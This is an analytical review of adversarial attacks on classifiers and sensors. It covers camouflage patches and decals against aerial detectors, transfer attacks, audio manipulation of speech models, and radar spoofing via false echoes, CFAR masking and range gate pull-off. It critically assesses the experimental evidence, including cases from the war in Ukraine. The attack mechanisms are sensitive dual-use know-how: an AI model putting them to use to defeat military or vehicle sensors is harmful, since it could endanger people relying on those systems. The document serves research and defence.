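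Other researchers start from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where most points lie close to any large enough set. For example, a classifier might be wrong on 1 percent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point on the surface almost exactly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap, which begins 2.33 standard deviations from the sphere's centre. Even then, half of all points lie within about 0.023 of an error, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, increases the distance only to 0.037.

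Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this type for a synthetic data set and found that trained networks came close to it. If real images behaved the same way, no realistic gain in test accuracy would remove nearby errors. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real data may lie on a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, in which case the theorem does not directly apply. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier can be right everywhere on such a surface and still be wrong just beside it, and that many directions lead off the surface.

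Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected inputs that a network assigned to one label with more than 90 percent confidence and estimated how many dimensions those inputs spanned. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the inputs spanned about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of an object. A set that nearly fills the space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional sets correlated with better resistance to attacks, but the researchers derived a causal link only for a simplified model.

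People recognise objects in images with just as many pixels, so the number of dimensions cannot by itself make errors inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also obtained more resistant networks by ordinary training on images with most fragile features removed but the same number of pixels. What a classifier has learned seems to determine much of how close the nearest error is, though geometry may explain how close it can be. Gorton and Lewis also propose an explanation inside the network, called superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Their evidence that changing superposition changes robustness comes from toy models.

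### What the attacker needs to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely. Zhang and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker has no access to the target and computes the change to the input on a stand-in model. Such attacks rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model other than the one it was computed on. Tekeste and colleagues also use the term for attacks in which the attacker can submit a limited number of inputs and see the model's outputs.

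Transfer can be very effective. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit-reading networks that differed only in their random starting conditions and combined their answers. Changes computed against one network made the combined answer wrong 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for changes computed against all twelve. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to models picking up similar fragile patterns when they learn the same task from similar data. In support, they found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

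The RAND team measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. It trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 73 percent accuracy, then attacked it with FGSM under different assumptions about what the attacker had obtained. The team replaced whatever the attacker lacked with a wrong guess or a home-made substitute.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
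| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |
| Neither, and blurred images for the stand-in | 20% |

The white-box attacker, who knew everything about the network, removed 65 percentage points, and the attacker who knew nothing removed 55. Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to prioritize protecting model weights and training data, but their figures suggest that secrecy would not have protected this network. They acknowledge in a note that the advantage from such details was minor.

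The experiment probably exaggerates how well attacks transfer to a real detector. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 × 32 pixels and show a single object each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the collection is so uniform that an attacker's stand-in model ends up very similar to the target. The team also used a simple network, chosen for speed over accuracy. A note says it had three layers, although the main text mentions 64 hidden layers. An opponent of a military radar or infrared system might have no comparable data to train on. The blurring test suggests that attacks would then transfer less well, but blurring changes images less than using a different sensor would.

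Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger photographs. They computed patches on four networks and tested them on a fifth. The patches still worked but had to be considerably larger than the changes that fool a single known network on a single known image. A printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app that the team had not studied, as long as it filled a large part of the picture.

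### Whether computation is needed

Part of the fall from 73 to 18 percent may have come from the damage that any change of that size does to an image, rather than from how the changes were computed. Zhang and colleagues report neither the size of the changes nor the accuracy under random ones, so their experiment cannot separate these two causes. Brown and colleagues included a control, which showed that computation clearly helped in their task. They pasted a picture of a real toaster into the same scenes at the same range of sizes, and it was much less likely than the computed patches to produce the label "toaster".

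The RAND team made a more direct comparison using audio. It tested four manipulations of Mandarin clips from 100 speakers against a speaker-identification model, which decides whose voice is in a recording. The computed attack, a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, adds imperceptible static. The other three manipulations required no knowledge of any model.

| Manipulation | Average accuracy |
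|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Reducing it by an amount too small for listeners to notice made the model misclassify most clips. An opponent may therefore not need machine learning to defeat a learned system, and ordinary equipment faults could do similar damage. The model had presumably learned from recordings with a consistent sampling rate, so the result resembles the losses on new terrain and at new angles.

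The test does not show that crude distortion is generally stronger than computed attacks, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack against a speech-to-text model. Against that kind of model, the RAND team confirmed that the attack could succeed 100 percent of the time. In one example, the model transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although listeners heard no change. The 12-point loss in speaker identification was a side effect on a model the attack was not designed for. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that computed attacks on speech systems are less effective than added static even in the attacker's best case, but the best case would have been an attack computed against the speaker-identification model itself.

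The manipulations also differ in how easily a defender could notice them. When the team plotted statistical summaries of the clips, the quiet, slowed and static-filled ones formed separate groups, while the computed ones were much harder to distinguish from the originals. But playing a computed clip into a microphone and sending it by radio added enough noise to cancel the effect.

Attacks designed for speaker identification have since done better. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, which G. Chen and colleagues published in 2021. The attacker only needs to submit recordings to a model and observe its outputs. FAKEBOB succeeded in 34 to 68 percent of transfer tests and in 70 to 100 percent of tests in which a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. Zhang and colleagues caution that experimenters usually run such loudspeaker tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

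## Camouflage against cameras

As with computed sounds, a computed pattern that fools a classifier as a computer file may fail in the physical world. Printing, changing light or a greater distance from the camera can all make it less effective. Researchers have measured this drop for patterns on cars, mostly in computer simulations and on scale models. The striped trucks and tyre-covered aircraft in the war in Ukraine are real and full-size, but almost nobody outside the armed forces knows how well their camouflage works.

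### What camouflage is meant to do

| Method | Intended error in a person | Intended error in a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blending in, such as green paint in a forest | Overlooking the vehicle | Missed detection, because little contrast separates the vehicle from its background |
| Breaking up shape, such as bold stripes across a ship's outline | Misjudging the object's form or movement | Reporting fragments instead of one object, or a wrong label |
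| Looking unfamiliar, such as a truck painted like a zebra | None | Low score or wrong label, because no training image looks similar |
| Computed pattern | None | Low score, or a label that the attacker chose |

An article from The Economist, which Infobae republished in Spanish in 2026, compares striped Russian trucks with the "dazzle" paint of British warships in the First World War. Dazzle disguised a ship's silhouette so that an enemy would misjudge its speed and course. The trucks' stripes are similar but are meant to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

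Good blending can also fool a person who checks the picture, whereas unfamiliar paint and computed patterns are easy to see. Unfamiliar paint requires no knowledge of the detector, but it should lose its effect once developers have enough pictures of it. A computed pattern can exploit weaknesses that ordinary paint would not, but the attacker needs the target model or a good substitute for it.

### RAND's jeep

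Zhang and colleagues tested computed patches on a Jeep Wrangler. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then drove it around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detection models.

When the team tested the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches had much less effect. In footage from about 100 feet, the models detected the Jeep as two objects instead of one. From higher up, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared.

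The test is weak evidence of how well printed patches work at close range. Two of the models were not designed for desert scenes, and the paper's main text shows example frames rather than detection rates for the printed patches. A Jeep reported as two objects might still trigger an alarm.

The limit of 100 feet depends on the camera and the size of the patch. An object of length L at distance d spans about f × L / d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With an f of 700, a one-metre patch spans 23 pixels from a height of 30 metres and 6 pixels from 120 metres. A five-metre vehicle spans 117 and 29 pixels from the same heights. At 120 metres the vehicle is still a recognisable shape, but most of the detail in the patch is gone. A defender can therefore often detect a vehicle at a resolution too coarse for the pattern to work.

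Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would need patches at least as large as football fields against surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and 250 kilometres away. They conclude that the method suits only stationary or nearly stationary targets. They probably overestimate the size, because a camera that could identify vehicles from 250 kilometres would need a far longer lens than the drone's, and that lens would also resolve smaller patches.

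### Patches on cars and around them

An earlier experiment had produced an effect from more than 100 feet up. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They put poster-sized patches on the roofs of three cars or laid printed strips on the ground around them. They then measured the objectness score, the detector's score for the presence of an object at a given place.

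| Parked car | Score left with a roof patch | Score left with strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street, sun | 25% | 43% |
| White, side street, sun | 29% | 75% |
| Grey, car park, sun | 51% | not tested |
| White, car park, sun | 75% | not tested |
| Blue, car park, shade | 21% | not tested |

These reductions hide a car only if its score falls below the detector's threshold. If the white car normally scored 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, the detector would miss it in the side street, where it kept 29 percent of its score and would drop to 0.26. The detector would still report it in the car park, where it kept 75 percent and would score 0.67.

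Du and colleagues had an advantage over the RAND team's attackers because they photographed both sites beforehand, from the same heights, and computed the patches from those pictures. An opponent protecting a fixed site could do the same, but a truck driver on an unfamiliar road could not.

Covering a roof with any pattern may also lower the score. In the computer tests, random patterns the same size as the patches reduced it by 22 to 51 percent. Du and colleagues report no outdoor test of a printed random pattern, so their field results do not show how much of the effect came from the patches' computed design.

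*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026, Incheon National University, South Korea) compared the two placements again. In digital tests, patches on the ground around the car reduced the objectness score by an average of 85.51 percent, compared with 72.59 percent for roof patches, but in physical tests the roof patches did better. Woo and Lee suggest that ground patches depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial obstructions can disturb, while a roof patch moves with the car.

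This contrast is less well supported than it looks, because the table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and repeats their figures exactly. The advantage of roof patches outdoors therefore still rests on the 2021 experiment with three cars. The 85.51 percent is also a fall in score, not in the number of cars detected.

Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 percent that rewards a detector for finding the cars and for placing its boxes correctly, with few false ones. It gives a different ranking:

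| Patch, tested on a computer | Average fall in objectness score | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| Computed, on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Computed, around the car | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Random, around the car | 20.7% | 27.3% |

The roof patch was slightly stronger even in the digital tests when measured by mean average precision, so the reversal between digital and physical tests may partly reflect the choice of measure. The random roof pattern removed 36 percentage points, compared with 50 for the computed one. Simulated weather such as snow, rain and fog lowered mean average precision from 56.2 to 34.2 percent without any patch.

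The choice of measure also affects whether including simulated weather in the calculation appears to improve the patch. Both studies conclude that it does not, but in Woo and Lee's tests, patches computed with weather lowered the objectness score less in ordinary images than those computed without it, and lowered mean average precision more.

### Decals that a printer can produce

Most computed patterns contain colours and details that no real sticker could show to a distant camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built these limits into the calculation in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their decal had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle, use only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and avoid detail too fine for a camera at altitude. To measure the printer's colours, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which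 came out 46 percent less vivid on average than requested.

The team tested the decals on 2,534 images of a box truck and two pickups in a simulated city, comparing each decal with an ordinary design of the same size. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the printable decal hid vehicles in 3 to 5 percent of the images in which the detector had otherwise found them. The ordinary design hid them in 1 to 5 percent. The difference was never more than 2 percentage points, so computing the pattern achieved almost nothing against these detectors.

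Segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, varied much more. The decal defeated DeepLabv3 in 77 percent of images, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary design, but defeated SegFormer-B2 in only 2 percent. The success rate against one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate against another, even when both do the same job. Restricting the decal to printable colours did not consistently weaken it. The restriction clearly strengthened the attack against three of the six standard segmentation models, though Shrestha and colleagues could not establish why.

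A further experiment helps explain why digital demonstrations look so impressive. The team computed a separate pattern for each of 24 overhead images, and every pattern defeated the segmentation model it was computed against. A single pattern meant for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 58 percent of the same images, and a printable version succeeded in 42 percent. An attacker with one sticker and no control over the camera can expect a 42 percent success rate at best.

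The camera's height had a strong effect, as in the jeep test. Seen from nearly overhead, the printable decal succeeded against the same model in 69 percent of images taken from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 percent of those from 50 to 63 metres. It also became less effective as the camera moved to the side, and never succeeded when the view was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In 21 pairs of photographs the distance matched the simulated heights, and the decal did not hide the vehicle in any of them. The team gives 13.3 percent as an upper bound on the true success rate, because at that rate 21 independent trials would all fail only 5 percent of the time. The success rate in the simulation was 12.1 percent. At that rate, all 21 trials would fail about 7 percent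 of the time, so the test neither confirms the simulated rate nor rules it out.

The upper bound is also less certain than it appears, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be seven trials, and the bound would be 35 percent. The only physical success came at a shorter distance than any in the simulation, which fits the trend with height but is a single case.

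### What scale models leave untested

Photographing scale models is reasonable because a picture does not record absolute size. At 1:24 scale, a 4.8-metre truck is 20 centimetres long, and from 2 metres away it covers as many pixels as the real truck does from 48 metres. The decal also covers the same share of the panel.

Shrestha and colleagues list other properties that do not scale: the way materials reflect light, the surface finish of a full-size vehicle, the air between camera and target, and the movement of the aircraft. They took their photographs indoors and on a driveway, from nearly overhead, so their result does not show how a decal would perform on a dusty truck in changing sunlight, filmed at an angle from a vibrating drone. Most of these conditions would probably weaken a fine pattern further, but glare or motion blur could also make the vehicle itself harder to recognise.

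Research on patterns that cover a whole vehicle has the same gap. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier tests had used only simulators or toy cars. A flat patch is invisible or distorted from many directions. Covering the whole vehicle overcomes this weakness, but the pattern must then work on every side.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China tested whole-vehicle patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. The simulated camera circled the car at distances of 5 to 40 metres and at angles from level to 50 degrees above it. A pattern counted as successful if the detector's score fell below 50 percent. Most earlier patterns worked well from the front, the rear and above but much less well from the side. They were also much less effective against detectors whose design differed from that of the model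 used to compute the patterns.

Liu and colleagues computed their pattern against four models of different designs at once, and report that it worked better than earlier patterns on detectors not used in the computation, both in the simulator and in real-world tests. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weaker defence. But the simulator tests used new locations in the same software that had supplied the images for computing the pattern, so they could not measure how far simulated paint and light differ from real ones. The test distances were also those of a street camera or a low drone, so the results cannot be applied to heights above 40 metres, where the printable decal had little effect even in simulation.

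### How long a vehicle stays hidden

Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern that hides a vehicle in 99 percent of frames would still reveal it every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames per second. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 50 metres between detections, and they expect that good software could turn these detections into an accurate track.

If every frame is an independent trial, the argument is strong. The truck's chance of staying hidden is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent, for 10 seconds and about 0.01 percent for 30 seconds.

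Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a camouflaged truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the pattern hides the truck in 99 percent of frames, at 30 frames a second. If the view changes once a second, and the detector recognises the truck in either all 30 frames of a given second or none, the average time between sightings is 100 seconds. If each view lasts 10 seconds, it is nearly 17 minutes. In the extreme case, the pattern always hides 99 vehicles out of 100 and never hides the other, so the detector never sees the 99 however long it watches.

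The experiments suggest that failures cluster. In the car park, the same kind of roof patch left one car with 21 percent of its score and another with 75 percent, and both cars kept their colour and position from frame to frame. How well the printable decal worked depended heavily on height and angle, which change over seconds or minutes rather than thirty times a second. For this reason, Shrestha and colleagues do not count repeated views of one parked vehicle as independent observations. An estimate of 3.3 seconds for the typical wait is therefore too optimistic.

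Clustering can also help the defender. When a drone climbs or moves to the side, the pattern may fail for many seconds in a row, and a continuous run of detections is better evidence than isolated ones. A system that required two detections in a row would confirm the vehicle soon after the view changed, whereas if frames were independent, it would take 5.6 minutes on average to confirm a vehicle hidden 99 percent of the time.

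None of the outdoor tests came close to establishing a 99 percent success rate, so the RAND team's conclusion that patches are a poor way to hide a moving vehicle still holds. The main reason, though, is that printed patches are sensitive to distance and angle. The calculation about frames adds little support unless someone measures how long the failures last.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The trucks painted in black and white stripes appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL, the drones include the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. The operator reportedly chooses an object that software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering from the operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said that a human always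 authorises the strike.

The paint could matter most when software flags objects. An operator watching one video feed would easily see a striped truck, and the Economist article notes that people still fly most combat drones remotely. But an operator supervising several drones may look only at what the software has marked. Once the operator has selected a truck, software that only follows it may not need to recognise it as a truck, and vivid stripes might even make it easier to follow.

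Two experts expect the paint to work for a while. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian robotics specialist, told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector if its training data did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. Both are reasoning from how classifiers learn, and neither they nor Brave1 have reported a measured effect. Views differ on whether the paint affects thermal sensors.

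The closest available substitute for measuring the stripes' effect is the random patterns in the patch experiments, which are also conspicuous, unfamiliar and not computed to fool a detector. On Woo and Lee's detector, a random pattern on the roof lowered mean average precision from 56 to 20 percent. In the simulated images of Shrestha and colleagues, an ordinary design hid at most 5 percent of vehicles from the detectors. The stripes could plausibly have a large effect on one detector and hardly any on another. A useful test would be to film the same trucks in green, in plain white and in stripes, and run the same detectors on all three. Without the plain white truck, testers could not tell whether the stripes or the absence of green paint had caused the effect.

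Humphreys expects any particular design to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and force them to retrain it again. Later pictures show a truck with a swirling pattern instead of stripes, so the Russians may already be doing this. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that both sides were continuously adapting. According to the Economist article, he also claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster.

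Zhang and colleagues are more confident about defenders, writing that updating a model against a specific known attack is often trivial. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. They could not estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone checks the system's work. A missed truck produces no alert, but in Ukraine the delay is probably short because anyone watching the footage can easily see the stripes, and photographs of them circulate on social media.

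It is harder to judge how many new images the developers need. They could add artificial stripes to existing pictures of trucks, or train the classifier on so many patterns that it learned to ignore paint. But the drones search for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, and green paint and the "Z" symbol help to tell the two apart. A classifier that ignored paint would recognise more trucks but be worse at distinguishing military from civilian ones. Stripes that only the Russian army uses would eventually make its trucks easier to identify, because after retraining they would be a reliable sign of a military truck.

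### Tyres on parked aircraft

Russian forces have laid tyres on aircraft wings, covering the outline that a classifier uses to recognise a plane and adding a texture that planes don't normally have. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command called this a "classic unclassified example" of concealment and said that many computer-vision models have difficulty with it, but RFE/RL's account of her remarks includes no test results.

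Several objections to patches on vehicles are weaker for tyres on parked aircraft. The people hiding a parked aircraft have time to work and can guess that the threat will come from above. Tyres are also large enough to remain visible at distances where a printed pattern would blur. RFE/RL points out that a long-range missile might be programmed to identify aircraft on the tarmac by itself, in which case nobody would be watching to correct an error. However, an airfield's location is known, so a planner can direct a missile at a parking position without image recognition. It is unknown whether the tyres have ever saved an aircraft.

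In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as at enemy commanders. He has a commercial interest in this claim, as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. His example from the fighting near Pokrovsk involves deceiving people rather than classifiers, with a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. He acknowledges this, calling the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also accepts that a false signature may work only the first time the enemy meets it, since a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

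## Radar spoofing with false echoes

A false radar echo deceives the sensor, so it misleads all later processing, whether hand-written or learned. Jammers were repeating radar signals before the 1970s, and the simplest detection rules are still vulnerable to the same deception. Learned components add their own weaknesses, mainly against kinds of jamming absent from their training data.

### How a returned pulse becomes a target

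A radar calculates distance from an echo's delay, at 150 metres per microsecond, and speed from the echo's shift in frequency. These measurements don't identify what sent the signal back.

If a transmitter 10 kilometres away records a radar's pulse, waits 10 microseconds and sends out a copy, the radar registers a nonexistent object at 11.5 kilometres. If the transmitter also raises the copy's frequency by 1,000 hertz, a 10-gigahertz radar will measure the object as approaching at 15 metres per second.

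Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, a survey of such attacks and the defences against them, write the signal that reaches the radar as a sum:

r(t) = Σ Aᵢ × s(t − τᵢ) × e^(j(2πfᵢt + φᵢ)) + noise

Here s is the transmitted pulse, and each return has a strength A, a delay τ, a frequency shift f and a phase φ. The i = 0 term is the echo from the real target, and the other terms are false echoes. All the terms have the same form, so if a copy is good enough, it can't be distinguished from a real echo by examining that return alone.

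Good copies of a radar's pulse became harder to make in the 1970s, when radars began to compare returns with the exact signal they had sent. For a pulse that lasts 40 microseconds and sweeps across 40 megahertz, this comparison improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 40 × 40, or 1,600. Random noise gains nothing from the comparison, and neither did the crude copies of the time. In the 1990s, jammers began to use digital radio frequency memory, which samples a pulse, stores it and replays it almost perfectly with a chosen delay and frequency shift, so the copy gains as much from the comparison as a real echo does.

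Noise jamming, by contrast, raises the background noise until the radar can no longer pick out the echo. The jammer has to cover every frequency the radar might use, so a radar that keeps changing frequency forces it to spread its power thinly. A false target only has to exceed the radar's detection threshold, and it can be weaker than the real echo. Noise jamming is also easy to notice because the radar stops working normally, whereas a radar that reports a false target appears to be working well.

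A jammer can create many false targets to clutter the display and overload the processing, or use one to draw a radar away from a real target. A tracking radar concentrates on a narrow window of distances around the target's last position. In range gate pull-off, a jammer on the target sends back a copy of the radar's pulse that is stronger than the real echo, then gradually increases the delay. The window follows the stronger signal, so if the false distance grows by 100 metres per second, the window is a kilometre beyond the target after 10 seconds. When the jammer switches off, the window is empty and the radar has to search for the target again.

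A jammer that only delays its copy of a radar pulse can only make a target appear farther away than itself. To make one appear nearer, it has to transmit before the next pulse reaches it, so it must copy an earlier pulse and predict when the next will arrive. Several defences exploit these constraints.

### A threshold that extra echoes can raise

Many radars decide whether an echo is present with a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) test, which involves no learning. The radar sorts its readings into cells, one for each combination of distance and speed, and compares the power in each cell with a threshold T based on the N cells around it. The most common version uses their average:

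T = α × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N, where α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

The x values are the powers in the neighbouring cells, and P is the false-alarm probability the designer will accept. The radar usually skips the cells right beside the one under test, because a target's echo can spill into them. The formula for α assumes that the neighbours contain only random noise, which is independent between cells and has exponentially distributed power. If the noise power doubles everywhere, the threshold doubles too, and false alarms remain as rare as before. Noise jamming also raises the threshold, so it tends to leave the radar's screen empty instead of filling it with false alarms.

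With 16 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, α is about 12.5. In an invented example, the noise has an average power of 1 and a real target produces a power of 20.

| Extra echoes among the 16 neighbours | Threshold | Real target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | Detected |
| One with a power of 10 | 19.5 | Barely detected |
| Two with a power of 10 | 26.5 | Missed |
| One with a power of 20 | 27.2 | Missed |

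The two echoes with a power of 10 are too weak for the radar to report even against a quiet background, but together they hide a target twice as strong as either. The operator sees neither the target nor the echoes that hid it. Two real vehicles close together can mask each other in the same way, without any opponent involved.

A variant called ordered-statistic CFAR sorts the neighbours by power and bases the threshold on one of them, for example the 12th weakest of 16. Up to four strong echoes change the threshold very little, but with five, the 12th weakest is itself one of the echoes. This method makes masking harder, but it does not reject a false echo strong enough to count as a target.

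A classifier further down the chain never receives the missed target, and the false one reaches it with a plausible distance and speed.

### Experiments with car radars

Most published spoofing experiments use car radars, which are cheap and widely available. These radars transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen above the echo's by an amount proportional to the delay, and so to the object's distance. If the chirp rises by 2 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds and differs from the outgoing signal by 0.4 megahertz. An attacker can therefore make an object appear nearer or farther by shifting the frequency of a reflection.

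Early experiments made the attacker's task much easier. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov (2021) made a radar report a phantom vehicle performing an emergency stop, with a consistent distance and speed, but a later research team says a cable connected the attacking device to the radar. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars, including some that used noise to make objects disappear from the radar's output, and says manufacturers urgently need to introduce random frequency changes.

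In *mmSpoof* (2023), Vennam, Jain and colleagues built a device that receives a radar's signal, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back. The device estimates the radar's settings from the signal it receives and doesn't need to be synchronised with the radar. The team tested it outdoors against a commercial 24-gigahertz radar platform at distances of up to about 100 metres. In one test with the radar on a moving car, the device added 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the measured speed.

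Across more than 400 measurements with a moving car, the median error was 1.8 percent for distance and 2.7 percent for speed. At 30 metres, that distance error puts the false object about half a metre from where the attacker wanted it. The team reports these results as "success rates" of 98.23 and 97.34 percent, but those figures are 100 percent minus the error, not the share of attempts that worked. The radar operated at 24 gigahertz, while newer car radars use 76 to 81 gigahertz.

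Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, went further by adding, removing and moving objects in the radar's output without knowing its settings in advance. Their system watches a few of the radar's frames, each a group of chirps from which the radar computes one picture of its surroundings, and predicts when the next frame will start. The prediction must be very precise, because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false object by 3 metres. To remove a real object, the system sends signals that add clutter around it, which raises the CFAR threshold. To move one, it hides the real object and adds a false one elsewhere.

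| Test of MadRadar | 90 percent of false objects were within | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car radar | 1.09 m | 0.12 m/s |
| Physical prototype at 1.5 gigahertz | 9.67 m | 1.80 m/s |

The prototype ran at a far lower frequency than any car radar because the affordable equipment could not go higher. The radar it attacked could only distinguish objects at least about 6 metres apart, which explains much of the larger error. Hunt and colleagues also simulated the prototype with the same limits, and the real prototype placed false objects slightly more accurately than the simulated one. This supports the simulated results for car radars, at least for distance, but the attack still needs to be tested at their frequencies.

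In a roadside demonstration, a car drove away from the radar at about 9 metres per second. When the attack started, the radar lost the car and reported one approaching at 10 metres per second. The radar processed its signal using standard frequency analysis, a CFAR test and a clustering rule that groups nearby detections and discards isolated ones, with no machine-learned components.

Neither team tested whether a car would brake, and both attacked a single radar without the cameras and other sensors a car might also use. Later descriptions sometimes overstate the evidence. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey, credits MadRadar with high-precision attacks, which fits the simulation better than the prototype. According to Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, team member Miroslav Pajic thinks the lessons also apply to inexpensive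 drones that rely on radar to explore dark places, such as for reconnaissance.

### What learned target recognition adds

After a radar detects an object, a classifier may try to identify it from a high-resolution range profile, which shows the echo's strength at successive distances along the target. An aircraft's nose, wings and tail produce separate peaks, while a single delayed copy of a pulse produces only one. A classifier could therefore expose a crude false target that passes a CFAR test, but a jammer can imitate several peaks by returning several copies. Calatrava and colleagues also describe false targets that reproduce the tiny frequency shifts from rotating or vibrating parts, so a false drone could fool even a classifier that checks for spinning propellers.

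Inputs computed to fool a classifier are a separate threat from false echoes. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) used FGSM, PGD and transferred examples to attack a small network that classifies radar range profiles, using 6,000 measured samples of three types of air target. A combination of defences cut the attacks' success rate to 9.2 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered samples by 2.1 percentage points. An attacker trying to achieve the same effect by radio would have to control how the transmitted signal combined with the real echo and the noise at the receiver.

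### Jamming types absent from training

Other classifiers try to recognise the jamming itself. They typically turn the received signal into an image of its strength at each time and frequency, and a network then labels the image with a type of jamming. The label influences which countermeasure the radar selects, as *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) points out. Changing frequency helps against noise jamming, but Calatrava and colleagues say that range gate pull-off still works against radars that change frequency. A radar that mistook pull-off for noise might change frequency and still lose its target.

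The network in *Research on Jamming Recognition Based on Time-Frequency Domain Weighted Fusion* (2025) correctly labelled 99.92 percent of jamming signals of a single type and 99.56 percent of mixtures. However, an ordinary classifier gives any new type of jamming one of the labels it has learned, and tends to be overconfident when it does, as Zhong, Cui and Ji (2025) note in a study of communications jamming.

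Open-set recognition lets a classifier label signals as unknown. In *An Open-Set Recognition Method for Active Radar Jamming Signals*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 types of jamming, trained a network on six and tested it on all 11. The network learns a region of typical values for each known type and scores how well a new signal fits. The team set a threshold score that about 95 percent of known signals would pass, and the network labels any signal that scores lower as unknown.

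When the real echo was stronger than the noise, the network rejected about 90 percent of the signals from unseen types, and its overall accuracy was about 95 percent or higher. In the noisiest condition, where the echo had a hundredth of the noise's power, overall accuracy fell to nearly 60 percent, and the network could barely tell unseen jamming types from known ones. The test contained equal numbers of signals from each type, so a system that accepted every signal as known would score 6 out of 11, or 55 percent, by the paper's formula.

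Even the good result may overstate how well the network would perform against a real opponent. All 11 types came from the same simulation, with the same radar pulse and the same ratio of jamming to echo. Some unseen types also closely resembled types in the training set. For example, one unseen type falsified a target's speed, and the network had trained on types that falsified distance alone or distance and speed together. Training on a different six types might give a different result.

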